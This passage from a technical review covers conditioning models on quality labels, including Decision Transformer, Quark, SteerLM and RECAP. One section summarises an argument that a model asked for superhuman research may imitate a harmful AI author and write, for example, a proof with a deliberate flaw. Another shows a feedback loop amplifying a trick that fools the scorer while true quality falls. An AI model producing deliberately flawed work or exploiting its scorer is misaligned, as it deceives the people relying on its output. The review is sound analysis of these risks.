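| Ordinary model, finetuned for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary model, concept in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary model, steering its internal activity | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The researchers then added text to the questions to try to make each model drop the concept. The model with the separate channel still scored at least 1.25 in every test, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. In one such test, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a publicly available model of similar size that had the concept in its prompt. But changes made directly to the model's internal activity weakened the control about as much as they weakened other methods.

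The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the separate channel, because the ordinary model apparently had no labels in pretraining. A fairer test would give the ordinary model the same labels as tokens in the text. The channel also protects a label only when someone sets it. If no one does, the model predicts its own labels from the text so far, and a poor start can again lead to a poor continuation.

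These labels describe content, and following them closely can make an answer worse. At full strength, the label for loans and mortgages made the model answer a question about the price of Kobe beef with a discussion of liquidity premiums and credit risk. A quality label might also be harder to teach the same way, because knowing whether a text is good or bad gives the model at most 0.69 nats of information about the next 256 tokens, much less than a list of features does.

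## Can a conditioned model surpass the best text it was trained on?

Whether a conditioned model can surpass its training data depends on the measure. Suppose readers mark essays out of 10, the best writer averages 7, and the best essay in the corpus got a 9. A model whose essays are all worth 8 beats the best writer's average but doesn't match the best essay. A model that occasionally writes an essay worth 9.5 has produced a better text than any in the corpus. Someone could also condition the model on a mark of 10, which no essay in the corpus received, and test whether it writes an essay that good.

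Exact conditioning can give the better average, as it did in the three-writer corpus, because the label leaves out everyone's failures.

Writing a better text than any in the corpus is harder. By Bayes' rule, a label can't make an ideal model write something that the corpus's writers never would, so the model can't surpass the best text those writers could produce. But a corpus is only a sample of what its writers could have written, and its best text may fall well below that limit. Suppose a corpus has a million essays with no tied scores, and an ideal model has learned how the writers write instead of memorising the essays. If asked for an essay in the top 1%, the model draws from the same distribution as the 10,000 essays with that label. Its new essay is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places in the combined ranking, so it beats the whole corpus about once in 10,000 attempts.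 That is 100 times as often as without the label, but someone still has to find that essay among the rest.

If a score never occurs in the training data, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it divides the probability of a text with that score by the probability of the score, and both are zero. The training loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to that score either, because it never includes a prediction that follows the missing label. Two networks with the same loss can respond to the label in completely different ways, so any success comes from how the network generalises.

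### Writers who know different things

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate a mix of writers without labels can't beat the best writer, but their proof assumes that all the writers answer the same questions. People usually write more about subjects they know, and this alone can make a model better on average across subjects than any of the writers.

Suppose half of a forum's questions concern cryptography and half concern law. A cryptographer answers 90% of the cryptography questions correctly and 30% of the law questions, and a lawyer does the reverse, so each would be right 60% of the time if they answered every question. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the forum exactly is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time.

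*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill selection. With two writers, $a$ and $b$, an exact imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the answers to $x$ that $a$ writes. In other words, the writer who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who answers it.

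A quality label has a similar effect even when the writers don't specialise. If both writers answered every question equally often, the unlabelled model would be right 60% of the time. But the cryptographer would have written 75% of the cryptography answers labelled correct.

The same paper tested skill selection on short texts about invented people and places. The simulated experts each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and mostly wrote about the subjects they knew. With enough experts, a finetuned GPT-2 answered almost every question correctly. It did better the more strictly the experts kept to their subjects. The researchers apparently took the model's most likely answer each time, so some of the improvement may have come from averaging out the experts' mistakes.

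### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also improve on its writers by giving the answer that most of them would give. The temperature, $\tau$, controls this. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 favours likely answers, and at a temperature near 0 the model picks the most likely one almost every time.

Suppose writers get one question right 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly over four wrong answers, so each wrong answer has a 10% probability. On a second question, they are right 45% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 55%. The table shows how often an ideal imitator of these writers would be right.

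| Temperature | Errors spread over four answers | One popular error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature also helps when each writer knows one subject and guesses at random on the rest. With three such writers, three equally common subjects and ten possible answers, each writer is right 40% of the time overall. Across the three writers' answers to any question, the right answer has a probability of 40% and each wrong one less than 7%, so the most likely answer is always right, even though it doesn't have a majority.

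They tested the idea by training transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The usual rating formula predicts that a player rated 1500 will take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The training data gave each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths.

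At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They exceeded those limits only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its data.

These models had no instruction to play well, so the improvement came from averaging over many players' moves. A weak player may move sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 limit, near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, and by more than five percentage points in some positions. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move, from 22.6% to 29.6%.

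Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because stronger players are more alike. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Random mistakes may explain the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not the difference between 1500 and 2000. This explanation is plausible, although the measurement mostly covers openings and endgames because positions from the middle of a game rarely recur. If it is right, averaging may add little to a model that already imitates the best writers under a quality label, because those writers share the mistakes they still make.

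Averaging also works on simple text. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, GPT-2 learned from 100 simulated experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped several ordinary language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare these models with the people who wrote the training text.

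An essay has no single right answer to vote on. If ten excellent writers open an essay in ten different ways and many poor writers use the same cliché, the cliché is the most likely opening, and a low temperature favours it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that at a temperature of zero, OpenAI's davinci model, without finetuning, often repeated itself or recited memorised text. Even for chess, Zhang and colleagues claim only that averaging removes errors, not that it finds solutions beyond a human expert.

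### Joining the good parts of different texts

Two flawed texts can contain all the parts of an excellent one. In the earlier example, each text has 20 independent paragraphs, and each paragraph is good half the time. A corpus of 100,000 such texts would have about two with 19 good paragraphs and probably none with 20. If every paragraph has its own label, a model that reliably writes good paragraphs on request can produce one with 20 good paragraphs, which would be better than any text in the corpus.

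A single score for the whole text may not be enough for a model to surpass the best text it was trained on. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample from return conditioning. In a two-step game, the player chooses a move that earns 0 or 1 at each step. The best possible return is 2, but the data contain only two games.

| | First move earns | Second move earns | Return |
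|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second game | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The data contains both good moves, but the return from the first move onward is 1 in both games, so a model asked for a return of 1 makes each first move half the time. A return of 2 never appears in the data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues assume that a model asked for 2 mixes the behaviour it learned in the same situation for the returns it did see. At the first step it saw only a return of 1, so it still makes the bad move half the time, and its average return is at most 1.5.

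An algorithm that estimates the value of each situation can solve this game. The first recorded game shows that a player at the second step can still earn 1. A good first move must therefore be worth 1 now plus 1 later, or 2 in total.

The counterexample depends on the assumption about unseen requests. A network might instead learn from the second step that the higher request went with the better move, and apply the same pattern at the first step. But Zhou and colleagues also have a proof that doesn't need the assumption, for policies whose only inputs are the current situation and the requested return.

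The proof uses two games, each with two steps and a choice of left or right at each step. In the first game, right earns 1 at the first step and left earns 1 at the second. In the second game, left earns 1 at both steps. Any other move earns nothing. The records of the first game contain one player who always goes left and one who always goes right. The records of the second contain one player who goes left then right and one who goes right then left. If each reward is replaced by the return, meaning the total reward from that step onward, the two sets of records match at each step. At the first step, left and right each appear once with a return of 1. At the second, left appears with a return of 1 and right with a return of 0. A policy trained on these returns therefore can't distinguish the games. Because the best first move in one is the worst in the other, the policy loses at least half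 a point on average in one of them.

Joining good parts from different examples is in one respect harder in text than in these games. In the games, the player faces the same situation at the second step whatever they did first, but a writer's situation includes everything written so far. If every strong opening in a corpus has a weak ending, then to write a strong ending for one, the model has to generalise from strong endings that followed weaker openings.

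In simulations, return conditioning did badly at joining parts of different records. Zhou and colleagues built a maze in which half the records showed a ball reaching the goal by a long detour, and the other half showed it starting along a better route but stopping early. The best recorded return was 71.8, but the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 when conditioned on a high return. Zhou and colleagues' method averaged 91.5. It learned to predict the result of each action, generated imaginary records, and trained a return-conditioned policy on those whose predicted return was higher than that of any real record.

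They also tested three tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up an object and placing it in a tray. Some records covered only the first half of the task and others only the second. The Decision Transformer never completed any of the tasks. A plain imitator, which received no request, succeeded 7%, 38% and 61% of the time, probably because it finished the first half and then did what usually came next. The two policies used different kinds of network, so the request may not have caused the failure.

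In a small test, Chen and colleagues got a transformer to combine parts of different training records. They trained it on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, then asked it for short routes to a goal. At each point, the model predicted which returns were still possible, the program gave more weight to the higher ones, and the model chose a move to match. Its routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them joined parts of different walks.

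Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* that a good request is both high and present in the data, and that a request fixed in advance often can't be both. Choosing a new request at each step therefore helps. In the two-step game, it would correct the second move but not the first, because the only return recorded at the first step is 1.

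For text, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested whether a model could combine facts known to different experts. One expert might know who a person's employer is and another might know which city that employer is in, but neither knows which city the person works in. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the single facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step facts that one expert knew in full. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for guesses based on simple word associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it correctly answered more than 60%. So a language model can combine facts that its writers knew separately. But this model was trained without quality labels, and the experiment doesn't show that asking for a high score would make a model combine facts this way.

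### Requests above the observed range

Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from the Decision Transformer and measured the return it got. The requested and actual returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost exactly on Pong and on two simulated walking and running tasks. They also report that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could respond to requests above the highest return in its data.

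A network can respond to a number it never saw in training because it receives the number as a quantity rather than a separate symbol. The Decision Transformer multiplies the requested return by learned weights, so a higher request changes the network's input further in the same direction. In the Atari version, the results then pass through a function that flattens large values, so two very high requests may give the rest of the network almost the same input. A control token that was never used in training has an arbitrary effect, because the network hasn't learned a meaning for it.

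The Seaquest result is weaker than it first looks. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues requested 1,450 points, which they describe as about five times the highest return in the data, so the highest recorded return was about 290. The Decision Transformer averaged 1,129 points, but plain cloning, without a request, averaged 969. If all these numbers use the same scale, cloning alone more than tripled the best recorded score, and the request added only 17%, which is within the variation between runs. The recorded returns and the test scores probably use different scales, perhaps because Atari datasets often cap the reward for each event. In that case, we can't tell from these numbers whether the model beat its data.

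Beating the best record in the data is also fairly easy, because the data were only 1% of the experience of an agent that was still learning. The same agent may have scored much higher in the other 99%. A professional player scores about 42,000 on Seaquest, far above the scores in the data. On Breakout and Pong, the requested returns were close to the highest in the data, and the model fell short of them. It scored about 77 on Breakout when asked for 90, and about 17 on Pong when asked for 20.

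Lin and colleagues tested whether a model would choose better actions than any in its data. Their task has one situation, and an action is a number $a$ that earns $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0. The data include only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, which all earn less than 0.75. The Decision Transformer had little ability to reach the better actions near 0, and predicting a suitable return to condition it on didn't solve the problem.

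They had more success with a critic, which learned to estimate the reward of any action. Their method starts from the Decision Transformer's action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \eta \,\nabla_a Q(s, a_i),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. With a perfect critic and $\eta = 0.1$, an action of 0.6 would move to 0.48 and then to 0.38, raising the reward from 0.64 to 0.77 and then to 0.85. The method keeps the action with the highest estimate.

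This works because the reward changes smoothly, so a critic trained on actions beyond 0.5 can correctly estimate the reward for actions closer to 0. Writing quality may not change so smoothly. A model can't move a word 10% of the way towards a better one, and a reward model may misjudge an unfamiliar kind of essay. Most improvements in writing also come from new combinations of familiar words, which is more like joining records than finding an action nobody has tried.

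A model can sometimes follow a text label it has never seen if the label consists of readable parts. Keskar and colleagues' model wrote about the right politicians when given invented web addresses with different years. But its training text described those politicians, whereas a corpus contains no examples of essays better than its best. Guidance amplifies the effect of labels the model has learned, so it doesn't need unseen ones, but it only changes the odds of texts the model could already write.

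### When the likeliest author is an AI

Asking for something no human has written may also change who the model imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also described the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote as if the report contained a solution. The added label made the text more ambitious, but the paper points out that one can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

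The paper assumes that an advanced language model predicts text by inferring how it was produced, including who wrote it. If someone asks for research so good that people today would almost never produce it, the most likely explanation for such a text may be that an AI wrote it. The paper also assumes that this AI might have harmful aims. A model that accurately predicts such an AI's writing could produce something harmful, such as a convincing proof with a deliberate flaw, even though the model has no aims of its own.

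The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that, under a model's predictions, AI systems write one text in 1,000, and 1% of their texts meet a very demanding request, compared with one human text in a billion. Then about one text in 100,000 is an AI text that meets the request, and about one in a billion is a human text that does. The odds are 10,000 to 1 that a text meeting the request has an AI author. If instead 10% of AI texts and 1% of human texts meet the request, the chance of an AI author is only about 1%. The risk therefore depends on how far the request goes beyond what people normally write.

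An extraordinary label may have a less alarming explanation, such as a scoring error. If a scorer mistakenly gives the top label to one ordinary text in 100,000, that error is as likely as the AI author in the example, and half of the model's output would be ordinary text. The request might also lead the model to write fiction or an April Fools' joke, which the paper treats as a practical problem but not a catastrophic one. The model could also write as if human research were further along, which the paper acknowledges would limit how strange the model's explanations become.

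The argument also assumes that the model reasons about authors in this way. A small network trained with "good" and "bad" tokens may not do so when it receives an unfamiliar label. And a model that lacks a superintelligence's ability can't write as well as one just by predicting it. The paper replies that a weaker model doing its best to imitate a harmful superintelligence still shouldn't be trusted. But even a model that infers an AI author may not infer a harmful one, because much of the AI-written text now online comes from ordinary assistants, which are a more obvious AI author to imitate.

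*Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking models for human work, and suggests labelling training text with its date and source so that requests can be more specific. A future date would make advanced research less surprising, but the future may also contain more powerful AI systems. Early signs suggested that models didn't reliably treat future dates as real. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be fake, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was also inconsistent, sometimes accepting an article dated 2100 after rejecting it for 2050.

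The developer could also combine a label for human authors with a label for quality. This works if the corpus has enough human texts of that quality. If no human text has earned the requested score, the model has never seen that combination of labels, and adding "human" doesn't determine what it will write.

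## What changes when the model's own outputs are scored and fed back?

A model trained on a fixed corpus can learn what earns a high score only from existing texts. If the scorer can also rate new text, the developer can prompt the model with the top label, score the output and add it to the corpus. The developer then sorts the whole corpus by score and relabels it, so that the top label marks, say, the best fifth of all the texts so far. The model trains on the relabelled corpus, then generates more text under the top label.

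If "good" means being in the best fifth of the pool, relabelling raises the standard as the pool improves, so the model can keep improving over further rounds. If "good" meant passing a fixed test, an ideal model asked for "good" text would pass every time after one round of training, and further rounds would change nothing.

The idea goes back to the two 2019 methods behind return conditioning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning maps a requested reward to actions instead of predicting rewards, and Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine proposed reward-conditioned policies. The agents kept gathering experience, so requesting high reward could also shape the data they learned from next.

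### Quark, a loop for text

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied the loop to GPT-2. Their program sorts the pool into equal groups by score, usually five, and gives each group its own control token. Let $y$ be a text written for prompt $x$, $r_k$ the token for its group, and $p_0$ the original model. The new model $p_\theta$ is trained to maximise

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big).$$

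The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second penalises the model for drifting from the original at each token. This penalty averages over what the original model would write, whereas the usual penalty in reinforcement learning averages over what the new model writes. It is therefore largest when the new model rarely uses words that the original often uses.

The main experiment scored text with Perspective, Google's service for rating how toxic a comment is. The models continued 10,000 harmless-looking test prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 25 times each. The comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, and the text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicted it.

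| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity | Toxic at least once, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 61.0% |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 36.3% |
| Krause and colleagues' guidance | 21.7% | 60.0 | 5.0% |
| Guidance from *DExperts* | 12.8% | 32.4 | 15.6% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 1.8% |

None of the methods had trained on the story prompts, so Quark's lead there suggests that its advantage carries over to new kinds of prompts. But Perspective supplied the scores for both training and testing. When human raters compared Quark with PPO on the main prompts, they judged each to be the less toxic one in 12% of comparisons. They found Quark's text more fluent in 28% and PPO's in 18%. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs often enough to give error bars, so Quark's small lead over PPO in the main test is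 uncertain.

They also trained models to change the tone of a text. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, Quark wrote positive continuations 46.6% of the time and PPO 43.1%. Keskar and colleagues' model, which had learned its labels from a fixed corpus, did so 18.9% of the time.

A third task was to stop a smaller GPT-2 from repeating itself. Human raters scored its text 3.00 out of 5 after unlikelihood training, which penalises repeated words directly, and 2.77 after Quark. Combining the two methods raised the score to 3.87, close to the 4.07 for the original Wikipedia text.

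The most useful test of Quark's loop changed only the source of the new texts. The labelled model produced toxic text for 18.3% of validation prompts when the original model kept supplying those texts, but for 3.5% when the labelled model wrote them itself under the top label. Training on fresh outputs more often, with the same number of updates, also reduced toxicity. Most of Quark's advantage therefore seems to come from feeding back better text.

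### What each round adds

Suppose the scores of a model's texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, the developer keeps the best-scoring fifth of the texts and trains the model to reproduce their distribution exactly.

| Round | Share of the original distribution | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 0 |
| 1 | Top 1 in 5 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Top 1 in 25 | 2.15 |
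| 3 | Top 1 in 125 | 2.74 |

Three rounds give exactly the same distribution as one selection of the top 1 in 125, but require generating fewer texts. To get 1,000 texts from the top 1 in 125 directly, the developer would have to generate 125,000. With the loop, the developer needs to generate only 5,000 in each round, or 15,000 in all, because each round starts from a better model.

Quark's selection is slower than this because it keeps the old texts. If each round adds as many texts as the original pool contained, the top fifth of the combined pool corresponds to the top 1 in 15 of the original distribution after two rounds, with a mean score of 1.94, and the top 1 in 35 after three, with a mean score of 2.29.

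Like any exact conditioning, this only makes the original model's rare successes common. Going further requires new variety, which can come from imperfect imitation, sampling at a higher temperature, or deliberate exploration. If each round restored the original spread around the new mean, the means would be 1.40, 2.80 and 4.20. That is optimistic for text, because the changes would have to improve a text as often as they spoil it, and most random changes to a good essay make it worse.

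But even if only one change in 100 helps, selection can make it common in the next round, provided the scorer recognises the improvement. This is the main difference from extrapolating to an unseen label on fixed data, where nobody checks whether the new text is good.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

The loop makes rare scoring errors common too. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a phrase that the scorer always overrates. These texts score 5, although their true quality averages 0. The scorer rates all other texts correctly, and the model again reproduces the top-scoring fifth exactly.

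| Round | Average score | Average true quality | Texts with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.11 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.44 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.44 | 1.31 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 100% |

A developer who watches only the score sees steady progress, while true quality falls after the third round. The trick becomes five times as common each round until it dominates the outputs. Quantilization's limit on hidden harm weakens at the same rate, from a factor of 5 after one round to 125 after three.

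Lu and colleagues measured something similar on text when they trained only on the top fifth of the pool. The share of prompts with a continuation that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The text had become odder and much more repetitive, which a toxicity score doesn't measure, so the result doesn't show how often Perspective was wrong. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts it trained on.

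Training on all five groups avoided most of this damage. The model still learned from ordinary text under the lower labels, which probably helped preserve its general ability. Removing the KL penalty had a smaller effect, lowering toxicity from 3.5% to 3.1% and raising perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

In the example with the trick, each round moves the model by $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. A KL limit of 3.3 nats from the original model would stop the loop after two rounds, when only 2.5% of texts contain the trick. The same limit measured from the previous round's model would never stop it. A KL limit therefore works here only if the reference model stays fixed, as in Quark, and it also stops real improvements.

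Another response is to update the scorer. A person who reads 200 texts from the original model will probably miss the trick, because only one text in 1,000 contains it. After two rounds, 200 texts should include about five examples. The developer can then correct the scorer and rescore the whole pool, including the old texts. Collecting new scores without correcting the scorer is not enough, because the same scorer would again overrate texts that contain the trick.

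### Conditioning on several qualities, or on words

A single score doesn't show what was good about a text. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions on several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and humour. *HelpSteer* (2023) used it to train a 70-billion-parameter model and compared the result with RLHF. A 13-billion-parameter model first learned from human ratings to predict nine attributes, then labelled a set of answers. The large model trained on the answers with their labels. SteerLM gives the user more control than RLHF does, because the user can change the balance between attributes with each request.

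SteerLM doesn't always produce answers with the attribute values the user requests. *HelpSteer2* (2024) observes that nothing in its original training enforces those values. In the revised version, SteerLM 2.0, the trained model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates how likely each answer is to have the requested attributes. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into target probabilities for the answers, and further training moves the model towards them.

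In a comparison on dialogue, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the finetuned model it was compared with and produced text with very high perplexity. DPO and the paper's own method, which conditions on comments written by GPT-3.5, stayed close to that model. The paper's version of SteerLM used a different scorer and different training data from the original, so these results may not reflect a weakness of conditioning on attributes in general.

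In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) train a model on sequences that contain both a good and a bad answer to the same question. Each answer is introduced by a phrase such as "a good summary". The model can look at one answer while it learns to write the other. Because the two are often similar, it could just copy the earlier answer, so the researchers hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. After training, the model is given only the request for a good answer.

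Seventy-five people compared its summaries of Reddit posts with those of other methods, judging accuracy, coherence and coverage. The table averages the three.

| Compared with | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Tie | Preferred the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on good answers | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Finetuning with one label per answer | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Unlikelihood training | 61.7% | 17.0% | 21.4% |
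| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% |

The second row is the most relevant because it measures what seeing both answers adds to an ordinary quality label. The win over RLHF is weaker evidence, since PPO is hard to tune and Liu and colleagues ran it themselves. They also trained on existing answers with ratings, so Chain of Hindsight as tested didn't feed the model's own scored outputs back into training. Its feedback came from fixed templates, not from comments written for individual answers.

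*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes feedback-conditional policies, which are trained on each answer with the whole comment about it placed before the instruction. A score can hide the difference between an answer that is "redundant but correct" and one that is compact but full of typos, since both might get 0.8. The researchers hope that a model trained on both kinds of comment can produce a correct and compact answer when asked for one, even if few training answers were both.

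In the feedback loop, the model writes answers conditioned on a favourable comment, receives new comments on them, and trains on each answer paired with the comment that answer received. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat both finetuning on only the accepted answers and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from numerical scores.

If the developer always asks for the same favourable comment, each round of feedback ideally applies Bayes' rule once more. In the earlier example, where half the answers please 60% of readers and the other half please 20%, conditioning once brought the share of pleased readers to 50%. One round of feedback raises it to 56% and a second to 59%, the same as whole-text guidance with weights of 2 and 3. The share can't exceed 60% without better answers than the model started with.

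### Beside reinforcement learning and preference optimisation

These methods haven't displaced the alternatives for language models. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes reinforcement learning on numerical rewards as the standard approach to both alignment and reasoning. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists conditioning on comments as one of four ways to train on verbal feedback, and places it at the opposite end of the spectrum from preference optimisation, which reduces each judgement to a single number. The survey also warns that a model trained to follow criticism may follow criticism that is wrong. SteerLM is still used as a baseline. In 2026, Castillo and colleagues trained a version of it on 361,018 conversations to compare with their own method.

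Conditioning can still take less compute than PPO, which normally needs an extra network to estimate values. Lu and colleagues report that Quark trained faster than PPO and with fewer parameters.

Reinforcement learning directly optimizes for higher rewards, whereas a conditioned model may ignore its label, as Zhou and Levine found on simulated robot tasks. The text experiments here mostly used small or older models, and the methods' developers ran most of the comparisons themselves. These experiments show that repeatedly training a model on its own labeled outputs can compete with PPO, but they don't show that it would for a current frontier model.

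### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The clearest recent large-scale use is in robotics. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its main network has about 4 billion parameters, and it first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The quality label is ordinary text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

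RECAP repeats three steps. Robots attempt the task while people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. The policy then trains on all the actions, each labelled according to whether its estimated advantage passes a threshold for that task. Human corrections always get the positive label. The developers preferred a stricter threshold to strong guidance, which can make a robot move aggressively.

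Training on data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In assembling boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled after the second.

PPO and a weighting method did far worse than RECAP when trained on the same data. Amin and colleagues say the comparison slightly favours the other two methods, because RECAP had collected better data than they would have collected on their own. But it may also put PPO at a disadvantage, since PPO is designed to learn from its own latest attempts and needed very small updates to stay stable.

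In each round, both networks restart from their pretrained versions and train on all the data collected so far for the task. This stops small training errors from building up across rounds, and Amin and colleagues found that it helped to avoid drift. Restarting doesn't remove scoring errors from the data, but refitting the value network can correct its estimates, as long as the human judgements of success are sound.

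*Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop faster by having the robot collect data while both networks train. Each round resets the threshold from the advantages in the newest attempts. On box assembly, the faster loop allowed 16 rounds instead of 2 with the same number of training steps and data budget. Across three tasks, it raised success by an average of 32.8 percentage points. This agrees with Quark's result that generating fresh outputs more often helps.

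The policy also receives its own recent value estimates as input, which indicate whether the task is going well. It succeeded in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 60% for RECAP and 58% for the same policy without that input, so the value estimates account for the lead over RECAP.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the value estimates had to be current by keeping the final policies and replacing only their value networks with older ones. Success fell from 87% to 64% with a network trained only on demonstrations, and to 68% with one from just before the online rounds. The swap changed the policies' inputs during the task but not their training labels, so it is only indirect evidence for refreshing a scorer. A direct test would run the loop twice from the same start, once with the scorer frozen and once with it refitted after each round, and have people judge both policies.
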